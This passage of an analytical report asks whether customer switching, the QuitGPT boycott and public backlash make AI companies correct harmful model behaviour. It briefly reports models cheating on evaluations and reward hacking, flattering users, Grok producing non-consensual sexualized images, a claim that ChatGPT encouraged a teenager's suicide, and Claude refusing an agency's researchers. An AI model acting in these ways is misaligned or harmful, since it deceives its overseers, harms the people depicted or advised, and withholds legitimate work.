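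OpenAI's share of firms hardly changed when Anthropic overtook it. Anthropic took the lead by adding customers, many of whom probably kept paying OpenAI. In May, Ramp reported that 52 percent of firms using either supplier used both, and that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. OpenAI's share could also have stayed flat because new customers replaced those who left. Because a single payment counts a firm as a customer, a firm could move almost all its work to a rival and still be counted if it kept one subscription. The series is good evidence that firms readily add suppliers, but much weaker evidence that they drop them.

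### Few suppliers and a few very large buyers

A customer who wants to leave also needs another supplier to switch to. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic (40 percent), OpenAI (27 percent) and Google (21 percent) together held almost 90 percent of the $37 billion market for business customers at the end of 2025. Card payments look even more concentrated. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on another card company's transactions, found that Anthropic and OpenAI received 97.83 percent of the spending it could identify on AI platforms. Google's bundling of AI with its other products may explain much of the difference.

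Open-weight models give customers, especially developers, an alternative to the large suppliers, but few firms have used them to leave those suppliers. In June 2026, Ramp found that 5.8 percent of businesses paying for AI used platforms that host such models, and 96.4 percent of those businesses also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. For now, a firm that leaves one large supplier will usually move to another, and SpaceXAI's gains in the autumn may give firms a third option.

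Spending is even more concentrated. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Most of that 1 percent are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) credits Reuters with finding in Anthropic's share prospectus that two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue.

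Buyers this large could discipline a supplier better than millions of small ones. A customer that spends $1 billion a year brings in as much revenue as about 4.2 million people who each pay $20 a month. Each of those people knows that her leaving won't change anything, so she has little reason to investigate the supplier or give up a product she likes. The large customer can afford to run its own tests, and it makes enough requests to encounter rare faults. If it threatens to leave, the supplier knows exactly why and how much revenue it could lose.

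The effect on deterrence could be large. The $50 billion company in the earlier example, which stood to gain $200 million from a harmful choice, was deterred only if the chance of discovery was above 20 percent. If discovery instead drove away one customer worth 12 percent of the business, the company would lose $6 billion, and a chance of discovery above 3.3 percent would be enough to deter it.

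But a large customer first has to object to the behavior. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. They have good reasons to care whether a model writes working code, leaks their data or lets an agent delete files. They lose nothing when the same developer's chatbot flatters a lonely teenager, or when a stranger uses the developer's model to attack a hospital. A large buyer would punish that kind of harm only if it feared for its own reputation, or if its managers cared enough to accept a worse or more expensive product. The largest buyers are also similar, so they are likely to overlook the same harms.

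Even when a large buyer objects, the supplier has cheaper ways to keep that customer than changing the model for everybody. It can offer a discount, or add a filter or extra monitoring to that customer's service alone. Some of the largest buyers are in a weak position to make threats, because they sell applications built on models whose developers now compete with them. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing products without approval. Brookings recounts that Anthropic cut off a coding startup's access in 2025 when OpenAI was about to buy the startup. The startup had good alternatives, since several developers offered comparable models, but a company that could lose access to its main supplier may prefer to complain only about matters that affect its own product.

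### The reasons customers give for switching

Price is the reason that comes up most often. *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* (Holmes, 2025) reported that some firms had begun looking for the cheapest chatbot for their staff. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp, 2026) found that some businesses were setting company-wide defaults that steered employees away from the most advanced models because standard ones were good enough and cost less. Such defaults let firms save money without changing supplier.

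Capability matters too, since new models attract users within weeks, but firms will pay only so much for it. Ramp regarded Anthropic's Fable 5 as the best model on the market when it appeared in 2026. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and after a month it made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic.

Reliability and data handling also appear among the reasons. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) reports that Kharazian counted cost and users' complaints about outages and declining quality among the threats to Anthropic's lead. According to Inc. Russia, some customers objected when Anthropic decided to store Fable users' data for 30 days, and Kharazian named data storage rules and price as reasons for the company's slower growth. Ramp also cites billing changes and suppliers'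 "policy stances", the second of which covers customers who switched in protest.

Safety, in the sense of protecting other people from harm, is missing from all these accounts and from the survey by Awan and colleagues, in which people rated nine reasons for adopting a chatbot, including answer quality, speed, value for money and word of mouth. The nearest item was agreement with the chatbot's censorship or content policy, which was what drew users to xAI's Grok. Safety's absence from the ratings proves little, because people were not asked to rate it. But in their own words, they complained most about *hallucination*, when a model makes things up, and about filters that blocked content. Those filters are a safeguard, although some of them may well have been clumsy.

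This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that businesses reward safety, if businesses take "safety" to mean accurate answers and protection of their own data. Customers will apparently switch to get those benefits, but none of the evidence on switching shows a customer leaving because a model endangered somebody else.

### Why switching cannot correct a fault that every supplier shares

Suppose three suppliers have 10 million customers each, and their models flatter users equally. Every year, 5 percent of each supplier's customers get tired of the flattery and leave, half of them to each rival. Each supplier loses 500,000 customers and gains 500,000, yet *s* is zero, and no supplier has lost money by leaving the fault alone. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes how dissatisfied customers can circulate among competing firms in this way, hoping that the next one is better, when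 they might have achieved more by complaining to the first. The suppliers would lose revenue only if customers stopped using AI models or moved to a fourth supplier.

Models often share faults because their developers train on similar text and use similar methods. If raters everywhere prefer agreeable answers, models everywhere will learn to agree. The models tested for cheating on AISI's hacking evaluations also all cheated.

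The best reply is that the first supplier to fix a shared fault could win customers from all the others, who would then have to follow. This does happen with faults that customers can see and dislike, and it is the idea behind a "race to the top". It works less well when customers cannot verify the fix, or when the fix makes the model slower, more expensive or less pleasant to use. If rivals can copy the fix within weeks, the first supplier also gains little from developing it, though customers benefit.

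Suppliers can also share a fault to very different degrees. Their models differ widely in reward hacking on Gray Swan's tracker, so a customer who knew and cared about the results could gain a lot by switching. But competition for that customer only gives a supplier a reason to do better than its best rival. If the best rival's model cheats in 5 percent of cases, a supplier can win the comparison at 4 percent, whether or not that rate is safe.

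## Measure what a boycott cost

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT over what OpenAI and its leaders were doing outside the product. It is a fairly easy test of the market argument because the complaints were public, which made discovery nearly certain, and people could try rival chatbots for free. The main unknowns are how many paying customers left and how long they stayed away.

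### What the campaign wanted

Attack of the Fanboy, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that a few dozen left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties across the United States started QuitGPT in late January. They took the idea from a video by Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, who argued that the effects of a fall in OpenAI's subscriptions could spread through the stock market and that fear of a downturn might influence President Trump. The campaign was therefore partly an attempt to put pressure on the president through OpenAI.

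The campaign's main complaint was political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Together, their gifts made up almost a quarter of what the fund raised in the second half of 2025. The campaign also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that carries out deportations, screened job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. In *Raving Against the Machine*, organizers told psstpsst that they objected to giving large technology companies free rein over AI, not to AI itself.

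Neither complaint concerns how ChatGPT answers its users, though some people who left had complaints about that too. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer in Singapore, was already unhappy with ChatGPT's coding and meandering replies when he heard about Brockman's donation, which he called the last straw, so OpenAI might well have lost him within a few months anyway.

### From pledges to dollars

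By February 12, the organizers had counted more than 17,000 sign-ups. Later that month, Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reported the organizers' claim that over 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, which nobody outside the campaign had verified. The forum post *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* put the total above 1.2 million in late February. On March 9, Bhargava (2026) wrote in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* that more than 2.5 million people had deleted ChatGPT and switched. These totals may not count the same thing. The campaign's website asked people whether they had canceled a subscription or had committed to stop using the chatbot, so people who had never paid OpenAI could also sign up.

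Even an unverified count can give an upper bound on the loss, if every doubtful assumption favors the campaign. Suppose that all 700,000 people paid for the $20-a-month plan, that all of them canceled because of the campaign, and that they stayed away for a year. OpenAI would lose

700,000 × $20 × 12 = $168 million,

or about 0.8 percent of the $20 billion in annualized revenue that it reported for 2025. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in December 2025, so the same 700,000 people were about 0.08 percent of its users. The share of revenue is about ten times the share of users because the calculation treats everyone who pledged as a subscriber worth $240 a year, while OpenAI's revenue works out at only about $22 per weekly user.

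| Claimed count | Share of weekly users | Largest loss in a year | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 (February 12) | 0.002% | $4 million | 0.02% |
| 700,000 (February) | 0.08% | $168 million | 0.8% |
| 1.2 million (late February) | 0.13% | $288 million | 1.4% |
| 2.5 million (March 9) | 0.28% | $600 million | 3.0% |

A more realistic estimate would also need the share of pledges that ended a subscription which would otherwise have continued, and the number of months before those customers came back. Nobody has published either figure. If one in ten pledges ended such a subscription and those customers stayed away for six months, 700,000 pledges would cost OpenAI $8.4 million, or 0.04 percent of its revenue. The share could easily be low, since the card-payment research that Nordqvist described found that paying consumers often cancel or switch anyway.

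The calculation sets an upper limit only on the loss from people who pledged. It leaves out anyone who canceled without telling the campaign, subscribers to more expensive plans, and people who decided never to sign up. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, told MIT Technology Review that a small wave of cancellations rarely influences a company, but that enough of them can create pressure. The campaign was clearly below that level at 17,000 sign-ups, but it might have reached it at 2.5 million, if that number was real.

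### The dispute over military use

At the end of February, QuitGPT gained a grievance much more closely related to how companies control their models. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that the department asked it that fall to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control.

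According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company thought that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger both soldiers and civilians. It regarded mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights, however well the model worked.

On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and told them that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. This was a customer's ordinary threat to buy elsewhere. But he added that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep hostile parties from sabotaging military systems. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the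 designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that same day, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced it on February 28. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* concluded that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. The department lost very little from Anthropic's refusal if OpenAI's models could do the same work.

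### What the app data show

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports daily figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On February 28, US uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled, rising 295 percent from the day before. US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13 percent that day and another 5 percent on March 1. Claude's US downloads roughly doubled in two days, rising 37 percent on February 27 and 51 percent on February 28. On March 2, Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Claude's in-app subscription revenue grew 60 percent over the first two days, so some of the new users were paying.

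People clearly reacted, but it is harder to say how much business ChatGPT lost. Lee gives percentages but not the number of removals, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. Use of ChatGPT changed much less. The number of Americans using the app fell 13 percent on February 28, but that was a Saturday, when use may drop anyway. By Sunday it was only 2 percent below the previous week.

The companies' sizes also matter, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. On Monday, March 2, daily users worldwide rose 10 percent for Claude and 3 percent for ChatGPT. If the ratio of 60 also holds for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many people that day as Claude did. Much of ChatGPT's gain was probably the normal return to work after a weekend, but the comparison shows that a rush of customers large enough to transform a small company can be hard to see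 in a large one's figures.

Part of Claude's rise had other causes than the dispute. The app ranked 124th in the US Apple App Store on January 28 and had apparently reached the twenties by February 22, five days before the deadline. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing a user's stored memories from another chatbot, which made switching easier just as people had a reason to switch. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also gained downloads faster than usual.

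Lee's figures end on March 3, and there seem to be no public figures on how many people who left had returned by the summer. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, found the campaign still active in June, when OpenAI was considering a share listing. Organizers were still recruiting then, but earlier recruits may have returned. A good test would compare the return rate of subscribers who canceled in the first week of March with that of subscribers who canceled in an ordinary week. If the rates were the same, the boycott would have brought forward some losses without adding much to them.

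### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI revised its terms within three days. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints both versions. The original allowed all lawful purposes and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The language added on March 2 rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covers personal data that the government buys from companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), the first version would not have prevented the use of purchased location records and web browsing data. The Department of War also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without another contract change.

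Axios attributed the revision to widespread backlash and reported that Altman had approached the Pentagon about it. He told employees that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". But customers were only one source of pressure. Altman had spent the weekend answering critics' questions on X, and some of OpenAI's staff had doubts. TechRadar quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the original language left legitimate questions unanswered. Altman may have worried more about losing engineers, who can take jobs elsewhere, than about losing subscribers who pay $20 a month. These pressures all came within a few days, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most.

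OpenAI also lost little by making the revision, since the Pentagon agreed to it and OpenAI kept the contract. Backlash corrected part of a choice that the prospect of backlash had not deterred. How much it corrected is debatable. The new wording prohibits "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, which may leave room for information about Americans that the government collects while looking for something else. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's shifting explanations only raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. The revision also didn't change the clause on autonomous weapons, which applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI argues, however, that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because it provides them only through the cloud.

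The value of OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement is not public, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that a one-year contract from June 2025 was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI would lose that much revenue if about 833,000 subscribers paying $20 a month left for a full year. The claimed 700,000 pledges fall short of that even if every one was genuine. A boycott by the claimed 2.5 million people could outweigh a contract of this size, but only if at least a third of them were subscribers who left because of the boycott and stayed away all year. OpenAI also had more at stake than one contract, because it had just seen how the government treated a supplier that refused.

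### What Anthropic's refusal cost

Consumers rewarded Anthropic for refusing, but its largest government customer punished it. The agreement Anthropic put at risk was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 417,000 subscriptions at $20 a month. The government went much further than ending that agreement. Within a week, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off or suspended Claude, though most had no part in the dispute. Hegseth's order to contractors also threatened Anthropic's sales to private companies.

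Only part of this was market discipline. The district court accepted that the Pentagon, like any buyer, was free to choose another vendor. But the government also ordered thousands of other companies to stop buying, which no ordinary customer can do, and in August the court struck down those broader measures as unlawful retaliation. Lawful or not, the government's actions made it more expensive to keep a safeguard, which increases *G*, the gain from dropping it, in the deterrence condition.

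The loss seems to have been smaller than Anthropic had reason to fear. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the formal letter covered only work done directly under the department's contracts, which left the vast majority of them unaffected. The district court still thought the government's actions threatened to cripple the company. But when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the designation in April, its judges described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) adds that the judges saw some evidence that Anthropic had gained financially by refusing. Ramp's data also suggest a gain, since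 Anthropic passed OpenAI among US businesses in May, though better products could explain that as easily as sympathy could.

None of this means that market discipline caused the refusal. Anthropic refused under a specific threat from a large customer, before anyone knew how consumers would respond. It told the court that giving up the restrictions would contradict its deeply held values. Its executives may have hoped for public credit, but nothing in the published record shows that they counted on it.

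### Model behavior or politics

App removals nearly quadrupled after news about the companies, although Claude and ChatGPT gave essentially the same answers on February 28 as they had two days before. The restrictions in dispute were not part of the model either. The district court found them purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them by technical means nor see how the department used Claude. Deciding who may use a model, and for what, is arguably close to a release decision and therefore part of controlling the model's behavior. If so, consumers did respond to something relevant to safety, but they knew of it only through an announcement. Because the work takes place on classified networks, a subscriber who left over surveillance will probably never learn whether any took place.

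Judging by the campaign's own numbers, people also seem to have joined over politics first. If those numbers are anywhere near right, about half of the 2.5 million had joined by late February, when the main complaints were still the donations and the immigration agency.

Two courts disagree about what the government was reacting to. The district court concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing them. It noted that on March 4, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority traced the exclusion to a contract term that Anthropic had refused, and found no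 connection to the company's advocacy. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The clearest objection to a model's behavior in the whole dispute was that it refused too much. The D.C. Circuit majority cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and accepted the Pentagon's fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges thought that Anthropic's training of Claude could itself constrain the department. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which the district court discussed. The agency was using the ordinary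 commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

Consumers sent Anthropic's app to the top of the download chart the same week the company loosened its commitment to pause development.

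## Trace what public backlash changed

Unlike QuitGPT, which was an organized attempt to take customers away from a company, most anger at AI companies has no organizers. A model does something shocking, screenshots spread, and within days the company announces a change. Sometimes this is the market correcting bad behavior, but the change may be shallow or short-lived, and the company may have made it to satisfy a regulator.

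### How to judge a backlash

A fair judgment of any one episode needs five pieces of information.

1. Date the exposure, meaning the day the behavior became widely known. Look for earlier reports that attracted little notice, because they show how long the company left the behavior alone while it was public but not yet embarrassing.
2. Date the company's first response and every later one.
3. Identify what changed. New filters and instructions leave the model itself as it was, and a company can quickly undo them. Further training goes deeper and takes longer. A policy is only a written rule until somebody applies it. The company can also withdraw a feature or return to an older version, as OpenAI did with a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.
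4. List who else was pressing by then, such as regulators, courts, legislators and app stores.
5. Check whether the fault returned, ideally with the same requests and through every route by which people reach the model.

The hardest part of tracing what backlash changed is separating the effects of public anger from those of official pressure. A company may act because it expects a regulator to step in, and a regulator may act because voters are angry. Timing can rule out an explanation, since an order issued on Friday cannot have caused a change made the previous Tuesday, but it rarely proves the explanation that remains.

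### Two corrections within days

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. The images spread on X around February 20, and on February 22 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. It began to restore the feature in August 2024, with a newer image model.

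Ridicule, or the commercial damage Google expected from it, best explains the withdrawal, because regulators had hardly any time to act. Conditions were also unusually good for market discipline, since anyone could see the fault in a single picture, it annoyed Google's own users, and Google could switch off one feature while the rest of Gemini kept running. Google had added the tuning to avoid known faults of earlier image models, so its desire to avoid embarrassment seems to have led to the new fault.

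xAI corrected its chatbot Grok even faster in July 2025, but the correction did not last as well. Grok posts publicly on X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls. Early that month, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in replies that anyone could read and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI began deleting posts that evening and soon dropped the instruction. Four days later it apologized, and blamed an update to the software around the model, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

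The first repairs came before a Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's posts on July 9, so public anger is again their most likely cause. But by xAI's own account, the repairs changed instructions and code, not the underlying model. Within about a week, the new Grok 4 was giving its surname as "Hitler" because it had searched the web and found jokes about the scandal. xAI changed Grok's instructions again. In November, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers, and French prosecutors began to investigate.

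The backlash did not stop the US Defense Department from announcing an agreement with xAI on July 14, 2025. The agreement was worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. The department had probably settled most of the terms before July 8, but it could have delayed the announcement.

### Two changes for teenagers, with the law close behind

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, which was before the public backlash began.

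Meta's case is the best evidence among these cases that expected public anger can change a company's conduct, but it also shows that the effect can come late. Meta's staff approved the rules despite the risk of a newspaper story, and that risk mattered only once a reporter had the document.

Meta's later changes followed pressure from parents, newspapers, senators and prosecutors, and no public evidence shows which of them Meta was responding to. A US senator opened an investigation the day after the story, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies on August 25. On August 29, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing self-harm with them. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety, the company announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, which suggests it did not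 consider the earlier measures sufficient.

A lawsuit made the allegations against OpenAI public on August 26, 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Over the next few weeks, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI, Meta and several other companies to provide information on how their chatbots affect children, and a Senate committee heard from bereaved parents. OpenAI then released parental controls on September 29.

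No judge had considered the case when OpenAI made its admission, so publicity probably drove the timing. The parental controls are harder to attribute to publicity because OpenAI also faced possible damages, which don't count as a reputational penalty. The prospects of paying damages and losing parents' trust both gave it reason to act that month.

More families sued in November, but mostly over conversations that predated the new safeguards, so their cases don't show whether those safeguards work. Not all customers wanted stricter safeguards. In October, Altman said ChatGPT's restrictions had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people, and announced that OpenAI would relax them for adults.

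### Grok's pictures of real people

At the turn of 2026, people used Grok to "undress" women and some children in photographs on X, and a public outcry followed. Grok had been able to do this for a long time. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media with a headline about Grok removing a woman's clothes in public on X. No comparable outcry followed that report for about eight months.

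By late December, Grok's sexualized images were much harder to overlook. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, over half of the content the group analyzed showed people in "minimal attire". A Gemini model judged that 81 percent of these people appeared to be women and 2 percent appeared to be 18 or younger. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) cites a later estimate that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images, including 23,000 of children.

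This history complicates the deterrence condition. By May 2025, outsiders had discovered the behavior and traced it to xAI, which is all that *d* requires, but the discovery seems to have harmed the company very little. The share of business at risk, *s*, depends on how many people are paying attention at once, and a single news report may not draw enough of them.

Officials were involved almost from the start of the outcry. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until the 9th to explain itself. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X that week to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year. On the 9th, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove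 X and Grok from their app stores. On the 12th, Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have a site blocked in Britain. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) reports that a restriction on Grok took effect across Malaysia the same day.

On January 14, the British prime minister told Parliament that he understood X was acting to comply fully with UK law. X then gave its main response, announcing that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The ban covered all users, but only where such images are illegal, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. This limit suggests that X was mainly afraid of governments. If it had mainly feared losing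 disgusted customers, it would have had reason to impose the ban wherever it had customers. Even so, public anger may well explain why governments moved so fast.

The fix was also incomplete. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), noted reports that the change covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok assistant inside X. On the morning of January 15, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear.

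The best public test of whether the new curbs on the Grok chatbot worked is Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, including 31 in which the reporter had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable. On January 27 and 28, it complied with 29 of 43.

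Compliance fell from 82 to 67 percent between the two rounds. With so few requests, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the figures don't establish that xAI changed anything. The company did not answer when Reuters asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests, so xAI could have built a working safeguard.

Reuters also found that Grok's public account had stopped producing sexualized images in large numbers, while the chatbot still made similar ones in private. xAI had curbed the public images, which are far worse for its reputation. But a private image can be as harmful as a public one to the person pictured, because whoever requested it can still send it to her colleagues.

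Legal pressure was also limited, as Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that Britain's Online Safety Act does not apply to AI chatbots in every case. The fault therefore persisted where the public and the regulator had the least influence. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open on October 14, nine months after it began. That day, Ofcom also told X that it remained concerned about how the platform handles illegal hate and terrorist material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

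### The cases side by side

| Episode | Time from exposure to response | What changed | Others pressing | Did the fault return? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | About 2 days | Google withdrew the feature, then relaunched it with a newer model | No regulator known to have acted | No prominent repeat | Public ridicule |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Same day | Instructions and surrounding code | A Turkish court, a day later | Yes, in related forms | Public anger |
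| Meta's rules on minors, August 2025 | Before publication; about 2 weeks for training | Policy, then training | Senator and state attorneys general, before the training change | Unknown | Expected exposure for the policy; cannot be told for the training |
| ChatGPT and teenagers, August 2025 | Same day for an admission; about 5 weeks for parental controls | Parental controls | Court case, FTC, Senate | Unknown | Cannot be told |
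| Grok's sexualized images, January 2026 | About 2 weeks from the outcry; 8 months from an early report | Paywall, then limits on public posts and by country | Ofcom, European Commission, Malaysia, US senators | Yes, in private use | Mainly governments |

Public anger worked fastest where everyone could see the fault and the company could easily remove it. Where the behavior happened in private conversations, lasting changes came only when officials or courts were involved. Anger also matters in serious cases. Without it, Ofcom might have taken months to write its first letter, and Meta might still have its old rules.

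The comparison also has a weakness, because famous episodes like these may not be typical. Researchers have collected hundreds or thousands of incidents to learn what usually happens after an AI system fails.

### What usually happens after an incident

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI failures harm the *deployer*, the organization that put the system in front of users. These harms matter most to the market argument. The researchers reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 in which a chatbot or similar text system misbehaved and a substantial part of the conversation was public. They then classified each by the most serious harm to the deployer. The researchers work at Giskard AI, which sells testing for AI systems and so gains if businesses worry about failures.

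Reputational damage was the main harm in almost 90 percent of cases. In about a fifth of those, the consequences were severe, and the deployer often took the system offline. Examples include Microsoft's Tay, which users provoked into racist posts in 2016, and the delivery company DPD's chatbot. Legal liability was the main harm in just over 10 percent of cases, and financial loss in only two cases.

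Reputational damage was the most common harm in the 68 incidents Le Jeune and colleagues studied, but deployers usually left their systems unchanged, which weakens the suggestion that reputation is a powerful sanction. Deployers changed nothing about how the system operated in 69 percent of incidents (about 47), patched it in 19 percent (about 13), and shut it down in 12 percent (about 8). These figures cover responses to all the harms together, not only reputational damage.

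The figure of almost 90 percent also depends heavily on how the cases were found. The study could include only public incidents, and journalists prefer failures that make a company look foolish. Suppose that chatbots fail 1,000 times, 100 of them embarrassingly and 900 in ways that quietly mislead a user. If the press reports half of the embarrassing failures and 1 percent of the quiet ones, it will report 50 embarrassing failures and 9 quiet ones, so about 85 percent of the reported failures will be embarrassing, compared with 10 percent of all failures.

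The severity ratings have a related problem. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an incident as severe if, among other things, it drew negative coverage in major international media, so the finding that reputational harm was severe partly restates that the press covered the incident widely. They acknowledge the bias toward public incidents and warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. Many of the deployers were customers of AI developers. When a car dealer switches off a chatbot, the developer loses one account, but the model stays the same for everyone else.

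A broader collection of incidents gives an even lower rate of withdrawal. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model to classify the aftermath of 1,060 incidents reported up to December 2024, involving many kinds of AI, not just chatbots. Public outcry appeared in only 95 incidents, about 9 percent. The organization responsible made a public statement in 51 percent of incidents, paid compensation in 6 percent, and discontinued a product or feature in 4 percent. Companies may have made other repairs without announcing them, as Xiao and colleagues note, so these response rates are probably underestimates.

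*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, covers 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. A language model found at least one action taken in response to an incident in 6,893 of the articles (71 percent) and sorted the actions into types. About 40 percent of the labels it assigned were for types missing from an existing list of safeguards, which other researchers had compiled from published frameworks. Popchanovska and colleagues added these types, which include withdrawing a feature, paying compensation, and action by courts and regulators.

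Popchanovska and colleagues also had to add a category, "Avoidance & Denial", for organizations that reject responsibility or insist that they followed the rules. In their view, this response limits the company's liability without directly reducing the harm. xAI's reply to Reuters about the sexualized images, "Legacy Media Lies", would fit this category. Because the study's count of responses includes denials, lawsuits and new laws, it can't measure how often companies corrected themselves. Despite its title, the study also doesn't test which responses worked. It counts articles instead of incidents, so a scandal with 50 articles weighs 50 times as much as a failure with one.

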